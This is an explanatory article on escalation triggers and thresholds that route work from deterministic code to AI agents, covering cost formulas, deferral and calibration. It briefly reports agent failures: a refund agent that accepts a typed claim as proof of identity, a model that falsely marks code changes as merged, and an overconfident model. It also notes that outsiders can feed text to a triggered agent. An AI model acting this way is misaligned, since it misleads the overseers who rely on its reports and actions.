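# Miscalibrated and manipulable triggers that escalate work from deterministic code to AI agents

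## Systems that run as code and call an agent by exception

Many organisations run routine work as ordinary software and call an artificial intelligence (AI) system only for cases the software cannot resolve. The software handles most of the volume. For example, an accounts department's program checks invoices against orders and passes the unusual ones to a language model. A cloud provider's program monitors servers and starts a language model when an alarm goes off.

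The *deterministic path* is the ordinary code, which handles a case by fixed rules and gives the same output for the same input. An *agent* is a language model that chooses its own next steps and can use tools such as a shell (a command line for running programs), a database or email. The *escalation trigger* is the rule, score or alarm that determines whether a case goes from the deterministic path to the agent. Most triggers compare an *escalation score* with an *escalation threshold*. The score may be an error count, a measure of how unusual the case looks, or a stated confidence. The threshold is the score at which the code hands the case over.

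A program can call a language model without handing work to an agent. Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents. In a workflow, predefined code paths orchestrate the models, while an agent directs its own process and use of tools. An escalation trigger usually passes work from a workflow to an agent.

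### An example: matching invoices to orders

A company that receives 100,000 invoices a day can use code to compare each line of an invoice with the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy, and at what price) and the goods receipt (what arrived), a check accountants call a three-way match. *Let AP Clerks Do the Work That Needs a Human* gives plausible rules for this check in its account of a demonstration system for accounts payable. The code tolerates a price difference of 2% and no difference in quantity. It also looks for duplicates, missing orders, missing receipts and budget overruns. The system calls a language model only after those checks, to judge how much a problem matters, who is responsible for it and which of five actions to take, from approving the invoice to rejecting it. The demonstration runs on sample data, so it is evidence of how people design such systems, but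 not much evidence of how well they perform.

In the 100,000-invoice company, an invoice that passes the match goes straight to payment. A mismatch goes to an agent that can read contracts and old correspondence, write to the supplier, and release or hold the payment.

### Why most cases stay in code

Cost and speed are the most obvious reasons for this design. Stagehand is a tool for automating web browsers. In its published figures for a simple login task, the first run, with a model choosing each action, takes about 20 to 30 seconds and 50,000 tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often a few characters long, and model providers charge by the token.) Later runs replay the stored actions in 2 to 3 seconds and use no tokens.

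Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, reports a similar gap from a Microsoft Azure system that handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month. The system can run a procedure in three ways:

| How the procedure runs | Tokens per run | Time | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent investigates within set bounds | 10,000–50,000 | seconds to minutes | about 50% |
| Fixed steps, some of which call a model | 1,000–5,000 | seconds | about 90% |
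| Code only | 0 | milliseconds | 100% |

Malik does not explain how the team measured reproducibility, so the 50% and 90% figures are best treated as rough estimates. At 10,000 to 50,000 tokens a case, an agent that read all 100,000 invoices would use one to five billion tokens a day, mostly on invoices with nothing wrong.

Repeatability also matters, because some steps have only one right answer. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and error handling are correct only if they execute exactly as written, and that sampling from a model cannot guarantee this, however capable the model. In *Building an internal agent*, an engineer at the company Imprint describes asking a model to scan a chat channel for proposed code changes and mark those that colleagues had already merged. The model sometimes marked changes that nobody had merged, and people then stopped looking at those changes.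 Imprint now lets a Python script run such a workflow and call a model only at chosen points. It still starts every new workflow with a model controlling the steps, and rewrites those that prove too unreliable or slow.

Errors are more serious when the step controls money. During a test of an early refund agent at Salesforce, an engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. Mui describes a structural fix: a verification function in code must now return success before the refund step can begin, and the model cannot override it.

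Auditors also like code, and its advantage over an agent here is that engineers can inspect the rule before it runs. With an agent, they mostly find out what it did by reading the log. Both can leave a full record, and Malik rates all three ways of running a procedure as equal on that count. An invoice rule's record, for example, lets anyone check that the price was 7.14% over the order and the tolerance was 2%.

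None of this shows that code gets better results. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) reports one of the few controlled comparisons. A language model translated COBOL programs into Python in both arms, with the same prompts and tools. Fixed code chose the order of steps, the retries and the stopping point in one arm, and the model chose them in the other. Fixed control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. It also matched the original programs' output on slightly more tests, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points across three models, and its worst runs were less bad. But the model-controlled arm more often produced a program that ran without errors and passed every test, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. On this evidence, fixed control is more predictable and costs less, but may produce slightly fewer fully successful programs.

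*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) credits fixed workflows with lower variance, easier debugging and tighter cost control when a task's stages are stable and known in advance. Real inputs don't always fit those stages. Skyvern's builders keep an agent in reserve when they turn a browsing task into a script because, according to *Asking AI to build scrapers should be easy right?*, writing code for every edge case would bring back the brittle scripts they wanted to escape. Such systems need an escalation trigger because neither code nor an agent suits every case.

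### Five kinds of trigger

Triggers differ in what they measure. The invoice company could use any of these, or several at once:

| Kind of trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Program error | A supplier changes its file format and the code that reads invoices crashes. |
| Failed validation check | The order lists an item at $5 and the invoice charges $8. |
| Alarm on a count within a time window | More than 50 invoices from one supplier fail to match within an hour. |
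| Learned score | A classifier trained on past disputes gives an invoice a 0.93 chance of trouble. |
| A model's own report that it is unsure | A small model reads a scanned invoice and reports 60% confidence in the total. |

A *program error* is the simplest trigger to build. Notte, which sells browser automation, offers a feature that starts an agent whenever a deterministic script fails. In the Azure system, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and broke the code that parsed it. The system switched that procedure to a version in which a language model read the new format, then returned to code after a run of clean executions. An error like this is easy to detect, but code can also read the wrong column and continue without raising one.

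A *validation check* catches some of those silent mistakes by testing the result against a rule. The $5 and $8 prices come from the documentation of Sage Intacct, an accounting product that lists such discrepancies as exceptions for a person to view. A check that gives a yes-or-no result often still depends on a threshold, which is the tolerance it allows. With a 2% tolerance, an overcharge of 1.9% passes whether the order is worth $50 or $5 million.

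An *alarm on a count* responds to a pattern across many cases, even if no single case matters on its own. It has two settings, the limit on the count and the length of the time window, and changing either changes what the alarm catches. In a companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), Malik describes using such an alarm to restrict an agent rather than call one. When the agent's failure rate for one category of incident passes a threshold within a time window, the system cuts the agent's authority over that category.

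With a *learned score*, engineers train a statistical model on past cases instead of writing the rule themselves, and the model rates each new case. Salesforce uses fine-tuned models of roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters (small by current standards) to choose which specialised agent should take a request, and many of these choices take about 50 milliseconds. A learned score can respond to combinations of features that nobody thought to list. However, it is harder to inspect than a rule such as a 2% tolerance, and its values can be taken at face value only if someone has checked them against outcomes.

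When the trigger is a *model's own report*, the model doing the work also judges whether to escalate. The Azure agents estimate their confidence in a diagnosis and pass the case to people when the estimate falls below a threshold. High confidence can also be the trigger. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes an agent that reads incoming alerts and opens a ticket only if it judges, with medium or high confidence, that the alert is real and actionable. A second agent rechecks the evidence and the plan, and a third writes a fix and opens a pull request (a proposed code change for colleagues to review). If the first agent were underconfident, it would leave real faults without a ticket.

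### Two deployed systems

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's family of AI coding tools, uses one of those tools to investigate its own alarms. Monitoring software raises an alarm and opens a ticket. A dispatcher, a long-running program that watches the ticket queues, starts one agent session per ticket. The agent looks through an index of 107 written playbooks, reads the one that fits, queries logs and accounts, and posts its findings to the ticket, linking each claim to the query behind it. In one incident, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

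The agent can read Amazon Web Services accounts, logs, deployment pipelines and code reviews. Its credentials for those accounts are read-only, so it cannot use them to change the production system it is investigating. It writes to tickets and drafts new playbooks, which engineers review. The on-call engineer, the person responsible for incidents at that hour, decides what to do next, such as escalating to another team or fixing a bug. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data and argues that the rest can be placed under extra controls.

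This account comes from a builder whose company sells the product, and its best incidents may not be typical, but the design is still informative. The dispatcher starts a session for each ticket, so whoever sets an alarm's limit also decides how often an agent is started. Somarouthu lists a mistuned alarm among the possible causes of a drop in availability, alongside a capacity problem, a fraud attack and a bad deployment, so the agent has to work out whether the alarm was warranted as part of its job.

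At Azure, an agent investigates when an incident matches no existing playbook. It may read whatever its tools allow, but it needs human approval before any step that changes the network. If the agent solves the problem, the system stores the successful steps as a template and begins to replace model calls with code as evidence builds up. Moving from an agent to fixed steps with model calls requires at least ten successful runs, with the same sequence of actions in at least 90% of them. Moving to pure code requires at least 50 more successful runs, near-perfect consistency in the model's classifications and a human review of the resulting logic.

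After eight months, about 45% of runs used only code, 30% mixed code with model calls, and 25% went to an agent. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik cautions that these observations come from one organisation without a controlled comparison, and some of the saving could have other causes. The results still suggest that the division of work between code and agents can change substantially within a year.

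### Needless escalation, missed escalation and the base rate

A trigger can fail in two ways. A *needless escalation* sends the agent a case that the code would have handled well enough. An invoice might exceed the order by 2.3% because of a fuel surcharge that the contract allows. Paying it would have been right, but the agent uses thousands of tokens to find that out. In a *missed escalation*, the code handles a case that should have gone to the agent. A supplier might bill the same delivery twice under two invoice numbers, and the code might pay both.

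How common each error is depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that truly need escalation. Suppose it is 1%, so that 1,000 of the day's 100,000 invoices need the agent. Suppose too that the trigger hands over 3,000 invoices and catches 900 of the 1,000. These figures are invented, but they fix the rest of the table:

| | Handed to the agent | Kept in code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
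| Needs the agent | 900 | 100 (missed) | 1,000 |
| Code would do well enough | 2,100 (needless) | 96,900 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate here is 1% and the escalation rate is 3%. People easily confuse the two because the company's logs show the escalation rate but not the base rate, which includes the 100 missed invoices that look like every other paid invoice. The base rate also depends on the code. If an engineer adds a rule that recognises permitted fuel surcharges, fewer of the same invoices need an agent.

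Raising the threshold usually reduces needless escalations but increases missed ones, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At Malik's token counts, the 2,100 needless escalations would use between 21 and 105 million tokens a day. The 100 missed cases might cost a few dollars each, or one of them might be a fraudulent bill for a million dollars.

### How this differs from an agent asking a human

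Much writing on AI oversight concerns a later handover, in which an agent stops and asks a person. In a typical case, from LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act*, an agent finds the fault in a customer's record, drafts a correction and posts it to a chat thread with Approve and Reject buttons. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact and reversibility into those it may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval. It also recommends a safe default in case no reviewer answers in time.

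Escalation from an agent to a person works the same way as escalation from code to an agent. When a score crosses a threshold, the case moves to a more expensive decision-maker, and the trigger can send too many cases or too few. Several systems, including Kiro's, have both kinds of escalation. In Kiro's, the alarm brings in the agent, and the agent's findings go to the engineer.

Escalating to an agent is different from escalating to a person, though. People make mistakes too, but designers usually treat a human reviewer as the last check, and an agent is poorly suited to that role. Elastic, a search and security software company, reports that its agents for sorting security alerts reach the correct verdict 92% of the time, up from 60% before the company gave them better context without changing the model. If the invoice agent also erred on 8% of its cases, and erred equally on easy and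 hard ones, it would mishandle 168 of the 2,100 needlessly escalated invoices, which the code would have handled well enough. The assumption is crude, since agents probably do better on easy cases, but the example shows that a needless escalation can introduce errors as well as use tokens.

The agent also holds permissions. The invoice agent can release a payment, whereas a reviewer who presses Reject leaves the customer's record unchanged. An outsider who can set off the trigger can also give the agent text to read. Builders therefore restrict what an agent can do once called. In the Azure system, as Malik describes it, each agent has its own identity and a fixed set of devices. The system sorts actions by risk and limits how often an agent may act and how many devices it may affect at once. It still acted unnecessarily in up to 5% of cases, though Malik reports that customers noticed none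 of them.

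## Where the escalation threshold should lie

The escalation threshold should lie where keeping a case in the code and handing it to the agent have the same expected loss.

### Comparing two expected costs

For a single invoice, let p be the probability that the code handles it correctly, and q the probability that the agent would. Let L be the cost of an error, and c the cost of running the agent once, including tokens and delay. Assume that L is the same whether the code or the agent makes the error.

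If the code keeps the invoice, it errs with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is L(1 − p). If the agent takes it, the company pays c for certain and L with probability 1 − q, which comes to c + L(1 − q). Escalating is cheaper when

c + L(1 − q) < L(1 − p)

Dividing by L and rearranging gives

p < q − c/L

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. The score here is the chance that the code is right, so the code hands over cases that score below the threshold, and a lower threshold means fewer escalations. (A score that rises with trouble, such as an error count, works the other way round.)

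Suppose an error costs $50, an agent run costs $2 and the agent is right 95% of the time. The code should then escalate an invoice when p, the probability that the code's own result is correct, is below 0.95 − 2/50 = 0.91. At p = 0.90, keeping the invoice in the code costs $5.00 on average and escalating it costs $4.50. At p = 0.92, escalating still costs $4.50 but keeping the invoice costs $4.00, so it should stay in the code.

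An agent that can release payments may also do harm beyond the invoice it is handling. If each run has a 0.1% chance of causing $5,000 of damage, perhaps because the agent changes a supplier's bank details, the expected cost of a run rises by $5, which is more than the run itself costs. The threshold falls to 0.95 − 7/50 = 0.81. If the code has an 85% chance of being right, it should now handle the invoice, because its expected cost is $7.50 and the agent's is $9.50.

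The threshold also depends on how much is at stake:

| Cost of an error | Threshold with no risk of damage | Threshold with the $5 expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | never escalate | never escalate |
| $20 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| $50 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| $500 | 0.946 | 0.936 |
| $5,000 | 0.9496 | 0.9486 |

A program that applies one threshold to every invoice will therefore escalate too many small invoices or too few large ones. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), for example, allows for this by giving each case its own penalty for abstaining.

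The threshold doesn't have to be exact. Keeping an invoice at p = 0.90, just below the threshold of 0.91, wastes 50 cents, while keeping one at p = 0.50 wastes $20.50. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result for a cascade, where a cheap model answers first and passes some cases to an expensive one. The loss from a wrong decision grows in proportion to the case's distance from the point of indifference. Engineers can gain more from finding cases far on the wrong side of the threshold than from adjusting the threshold's second decimal place.

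### Chow's rule and the infallible expert

C. K. Chow worked out an early version of this rule for pattern recognition in a 1970 paper. Under Chow's rule, a classifier rejects an input when the probability of its most likely category falls below a threshold, and a more expensive person or system then handles it (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, 2000). If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, the threshold is 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the classifier should answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

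Chow's threshold is q − c/L with q = 1 and L = 1, which assumes that a rejected case carries a fixed penalty and is always decided correctly afterwards. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold, 1 − c/L, without fixing L, for a language model that must decide whether to act or ask a person. Assuming that the person is always right suits this setting, because the paper defines the correct answer as the one the person prefers.

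The threshold 1 − c/L is too high for an agent that errs 5% of the time. For the $50 invoice, the formula gives 0.96, but the right threshold is 0.91, or 0.81 with the risk of damage. At a threshold of 0.96, an invoice with p = 0.95 would go to the agent at an expected cost of $4.50, or $9.50 with the risk of damage, although keeping it in code would have an expected cost of only $2.50.

A designer can correct Chow's formula by adding the expected cost of the agent's errors to the cost of rejection. For the invoice, the total is $2 + $2.50 = $4.50, so the threshold is again 1 − 4.50/50 = 0.91. This correction works only if the agent is equally reliable on every case.

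A model that decides for itself whether to escalate has an implicit threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They told each model how accurate the available evidence was, asked for a prediction, and then asked whether to act on it or escalate. From the answers, they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For two others, the estimate exceeded 100%, which means they tended to escalate even when the evidence was almost perfect.

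Stating the costs helped some models more than others. The stated cost of a wrong answer was four times that of an escalation, which puts the right threshold at 75%. With this information, Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but adding extended reasoning brought it to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes. These are small or older models, and current ones may follow stated costs better. Even so, a gap of 38 points within one family means that a team should measure a model's threshold before relying on it. After being trained to write out the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, provided the prompt stated the accuracy. But if a team knows the costs and the accuracy, ordinary code can do the same arithmetic for free.

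### Setting the threshold by error rate

The harm from some errors is hard to quantify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. Instead of quantifying the harm, the paper uses *selective prediction*, in which a predictor answers some cases and abstains on the rest, and the user sets a limit on how often its answers may be wrong.

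*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines *coverage* as the share of all cases that the predictor answers, and *selective risk* as its average loss on those cases, which is its error rate if every error counts the same. In the invoice company's table, the code kept 97,000 of 100,000 invoices, including 100 that should have gone to the agent. If those 100 are the code's only errors, coverage is 97% and selective risk is 100/97,000, or about 0.1%.

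A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, selective risk too. The risk-coverage curve plots this trade-off, and Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote a procedure for choosing a point on it. They took a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy and ranked about 5,000 labelled images by the network's confidence. They then searched for the threshold that kept the most images while keeping a statistical bound on the error rate below a target. For a target of 1%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, the network answered 78.6% of a fresh set of images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96%.

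Their figures also show that, under the stricter target, the network abstained on 21% of the images, though it would have misclassified only about 6.5% if it had answered them all. Roughly three quarters of the images it rejected were therefore ones it had classified correctly.

A team that sets an error target also implicitly sets a cost per error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that fixing the cost of abstaining, the error rate or the coverage leads to the same kind of rule, which keeps a case when its expected loss is below some threshold. The cost of an error can therefore be worked out from the threshold a team has chosen. With a $2 agent that is right 95% of the time, a confidence threshold of 0.60 makes sense only if an error costs about $5.71, and a threshold of 0.94 only if it costs $200. If the finance department thinks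 an error costs $50, both thresholds are wrong.

A manager who insists that the code must never miss a case may in effect be asking for the agent to read every invoice. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some simple kinds of classifier, there are distributions of cases on which the classifier can guarantee no errors only by declining to answer any of them. On more favourable distributions, they find, it can guarantee no errors and still answer a good share of cases.

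Selective risk also excludes errors on the rejected cases. The invoice company could meet a target error rate of 0.1% on the invoices its code keeps while the agent mishandles a tenth of the invoices the code escalates.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* puts the second decision-maker's errors into the calculation. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train a model that can either predict or pass the case on, and score the system as a whole. Let s be 1 if the model passes a case and 0 if it keeps it. The training procedure minimises the sum, over all cases, of

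(1 − s) × (the model's loss) + s × (the other decision-maker's loss + a fixed charge for passing)

Only one of the two terms applies to each case, so training favors passing a case only if the other decision-maker is likely to do better on it. Chow's setting, which has a fixed penalty for rejection, is the special case of learning to defer in which the other decision-maker's loss is the same on every case.

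Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that screens for melanoma. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on its confidence would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should classify them itself despite its low confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when there is no penalty for asking the expert, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about that case. Jitkrittum and colleagues add a penalty for using the second model and get the rule derived above, with separate values of p and q for each case.

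Training a classifier together with the rule for deferring to an expert can also change what the classifier learns. Mozannar and Sontag describe a classifier that can separate categories only with a straight line. It is given two groups of cases, and the expert handles the larger group perfectly. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and fails to separate the categories in either. If it is trained jointly with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. Engineers with limited time to write invoice rules by hand face a similar choice. A new rule is worth most on cases that the agent handles badly or expensively, which may not be the cases where the code fails most often.

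*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how later researchers extended the method to several experts. In the simple cost model, the best candidate to call is the one with the highest value of q − c/L. Suppose a clerk costs $12 and is right 99% of the time. If an error on an invoice costs $50, the clerk's value is 0.75 and the agent's is 0.91, so the agent should take any such invoice that the code escalates. If an error costs $5,000, the clerk's value rises to 0.988 and the agent's to 0.950, so the invoice should go straight to the clerk.

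Learning an escalation rule requires records of how the code and the agent perform on the same cases, and an attacker may be able to study the learned rule and exploit it. Many designers use a simpler rule.

### The argument for escalating when the code is unsure

The simpler policy is to escalate whenever the code's confidence is low. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Cases with low confidence are the ones the code gets wrong.
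2. The agent does better on those cases.
3. The improvement is worth more than the agent costs.
4. Handing the case over adds no new harm.

All four hold often enough to make the policy popular, and each of them fails on some ordinary cases.

A confidence score can miss errors and flag correct work. A duplicate bill with a new invoice number can pass every check, and any confidence score built from those checks will then be high. Geifman and El-Yaniv's network had correctly classified most of the photographs it rejected for low confidence.

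The second kind of mismatch weakens the argument less than it seems to. At p = 0.80 the code would be right four times out of five, but leaving a $50 invoice to the code costs $10 on average, while escalating it costs $4.50. A well-placed threshold can therefore produce many needless escalations, so finding many in a log doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. Low confidence only has to mark cases where the code's error rate exceeds the agent's by more than c/L. Whether the stated confidence matches the real error rate is a separate problem.

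Whether to escalate an invoice should depend partly on how much better the agent would do, because some invoices are hard for both the code and the agent. If a scan is so blurred that the code has a 50% chance of reading the total correctly and the agent has a 53% chance, the expected cost is $25.00 if the code keeps the invoice and $25.50 if it escalates. The invoice should therefore stay with the code despite its low confidence, or go to someone who can phone the supplier.

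Jitkrittum and colleagues produced this failure in two image-recognition experiments. In the first, a small general model could defer to a larger model trained on all the dog photographs but as little as 2% of the others. A rule based on the small model's confidence sent the larger model unclear photographs of other things, which it was bad at classifying. In the second, they randomly labelled the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories, so neither model could learn those categories. The confidence rule still sent images from those categories to the larger model, which did no better than the small one.

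The same paper shows that a threshold on confidence gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and the number of escalations if ranking the cases by p gives the same order as ranking them by p − q, the first model's advantage over the second. The two orders agree, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every case. When the researchers replaced the dog specialist with a model trained on all the photographs, more elaborate rules improved little on a confidence threshold.

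Language models show how much q can vary. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) gave 257 programming tasks to a small model and a larger one from the same family. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the larger one 80.9%. But of the 97 tasks the small model failed, the larger one solved only 54, or 56%. The totals imply that the larger model failed 6 of the 160 tasks the small model solved. A designer who used q = 0.81 in the formula would overestimate how much escalation helps on the tasks the small model fails.

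One remedy is to directly predict the gain from escalating. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from the first model's output alone, how much better the second would do. It beat the confidence rule in both failure cases, though it overfitted in one variant of the dog experiment. In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) built a tiny model to predict a large language model's confidence before calling it. They combined that prediction with signals from inside the cascade's small model to find questions that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right. This cut escalations by up to 42.5%. The invoice company could do something similar by running its agent on a sample of old invoices and recording where the agent corrected the code's output.

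Work should escalate only when the expected saving from fewer errors exceeds the cost of running the agent. Suppose an error on a stationery invoice would cost $20, and p = 0.88. The agent would reduce the chance of error from 12% to 5%, which is worth $1.40, but the run costs $2, so the invoice should stay in the code. If an error would cost $5,000, the same reduction is worth $350 and the invoice should escalate, but a rule that uses only confidence would handle both invoices the same way.

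**Whether escalation adds harm.** Chow's classifier and the models above pass a case to someone who gives an answer, but an agent also acts. The invoice agent's 0.1% chance of causing $5,000 of damage moved the threshold by ten points, and nobody can measure such a chance precisely. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without an incident, and one with a rate of 0.2% still has a 14% chance. So 1,000 runs without an incident are little help in choosing between a threshold of 0.81 and one of 0.71.

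Restricting the agent is often easier than estimating the risk. If the agent can read records and recommend a payment but can't release one, most of the $5 disappears and the threshold moves back towards 0.91, so the company can escalate more cases. The threshold and the permissions therefore need to change together, because giving the agent a new tool changes the right threshold even if the code, the invoices and the model stay the same.

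### Thresholds that change during a task

The rule so far assumes a single decision, but many tasks run in steps, and each step adds evidence. Shaikh analyses a small model that writes an answer token by token and can hand the task to a larger one at any point. The same reasoning applies to a script that runs a series of checks.

A short-sighted rule compares only two options at each step, handing over now and finishing alone. If there are T steps and each costs k, then at step t the rule escalates when the estimated chance of success is below

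q − c/L + (T − t)k/L

The last term is the cost of the remaining steps, which an immediate handover would save. It shrinks as the work proceeds, so this threshold starts high and falls to q − c/L at the final step.

The comparison leaves out a third option, which is to take one more step before deciding. Suppose the code's chance p of being right about a $50 invoice is 0.60. This is below 0.91, so the short-sighted rule escalates, at an expected cost of $4.50. But a ten-cent search of the warehouse records has a 60% chance of raising p to 0.98 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0.03. If p rises, the company keeps the invoice, at an expected cost of $1.00. If p falls, it escalates for $4.50. The expected cost of searching first is therefore $0.10 + 0.6 × $1.00 + 0.4 × $4.50 = $2.50.

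The company gains from the search because it can act differently on good news and bad. It doesn't expect the news to be good, since the average of p after the search is still 0.60. Shaikh compares the search with a stock option, which has value even if nobody can predict which way the price will move.

This is why the short-sighted rule escalates too much at the start. Shaikh simulated 40,000 queries of 40 steps each, with a small model that was right 60% of the time and a large one that was right 90% of the time. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each step. The short-sighted threshold began at 0.828, far above the starting estimate of 0.60, and the rule escalated 62% of the queries at the first token. The best schedule, computed backwards from the last step, rose only from 0.02 to 0.08 during the task, then jumped to 0.75 at the final step, when no more evidence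 could arrive.

| Rule | Queries escalated | Correct answers | Running cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted threshold | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Best schedule | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

Waiting looks good here because the step cost is so small compared with the handover cost. When Shaikh raised the step cost tenfold, to 0.02, the best threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, which means escalating almost everything immediately. It then fell to about 0.20 near step 37 and rose again towards the end. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the best threshold always rises during a task, but Shaikh withdrew the claim after finding counterexamples.

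For most deterministic code, another check costs a fraction of a cent, which favours waiting before escalating. But during an incident, delay is expensive. If a failed payment service loses $100 a minute, five more minutes of automated checks cost $500, and handing over to an agent early may be cheaper even if the checks would probably have found the fault.

There is less evidence from real models. On the 257 programming tasks, Shaikh tested a constant threshold of 0.5 on an estimate that the system updated as the small model wrote. The system handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and solved 74.7% of them using 2% fewer tokens than the small model alone. Waiting for each complete answer before deciding took 41% more tokens to reach about the same accuracy. However, this comparison weights tokens from both models equally, so the saving in money would be smaller.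 The early estimates also barely distinguished successes from failures, scoring 0.51 at the start and 0.76 by the end on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody has yet shown that the changing schedule beats a good constant threshold outside the simulation.

Shaikh's model also allows a handover at any step, with nothing lost except the work already done. But in an invoice program, any handover has to happen before the program releases the payment. At the last check before release, the threshold should be the full q − c/L, however low it was earlier.

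## Scores that misstate the chance of error

The escalation rule depends on p, the probability that the code is right about a case. A program can't measure p directly, so it uses a score instead, and the rule is only as reliable as the match between the score and p.

### How to measure calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. Of all the invoices that score 0.90, the code should handle 90% correctly, and the same should hold at every other score. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define perfect calibration as

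Pr(the answer is right | score = t) = t, for every t from 0 to 1

A team can't tell from a single invoice whether its score was accurate, because the code either handled it correctly or didn't. The team therefore groups cases with known outcomes by score range and compares the average score in each group with the share the code handled correctly.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this for research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. Instances of the model then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers dropped 13 that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87:

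| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The simplest summary is the average stated probability minus the share solved. Here that is 61.7% minus 10.3%, so the model was overconfident by about 51 points. But errors in opposite directions cancel in this summary. If half of a company's scores are 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, the average gap is zero even though many decisions are still wrong. *Expected calibration error* avoids this by averaging the size of the gap in each band, regardless of direction, weighted by the number of cases in the band. For the conjectures it is 0.513, almost exactly the overall gap, because the model was overconfident in every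 band.

Expected calibration error changes with the choice of bands. Partly for this reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prefers the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. ChatGPT scored 0.351 on the conjectures, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

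A score can do well on all these measures and still be useless for choosing between cases. Giving every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have produced no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.09, but would not have shown which conjectures to attempt. The usual measure of how well a score separates successes from failures is *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. ChatGPT's AUROC was 0.714, a rough estimate because it rests on nine successes, but the scores did carry information. ChatGPT solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70.

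Some of the 51-point gap probably comes from selection. The model listed only conjectures that it rated at 50% or higher, and when a forecaster's errors go both ways, a disproportionate number of its high ratings are overestimates. A trigger selects in the same way, because the code keeps the invoices with the highest scores, so a disproportionate number of the overestimates are among invoices that the agent never sees.

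### Ordinary code and silent errors

Unlike a language model, which can give a probability of error, ordinary code has no built-in estimate, so engineers use a stand-in such as an exception, a count of failed checks or a match score.

These stand-ins can look like probabilities when they aren't. A function that compares supplier names might return the share of characters that agree. "Northfield Supplies 1" and "Northfield Supplies 2" agree in 20 of 21 characters, for a similarity of 0.95, but they may be two companies with two bank accounts, and 0.95 is not the chance that a payment reaches the right one. To get a probability, the company has to look at outcomes. If 700 of the last 1,000 invoices with exactly one failed check turned out to be correct, then p is about 0.70 for an invoice with one failed check, as long as the invoices stay similar.

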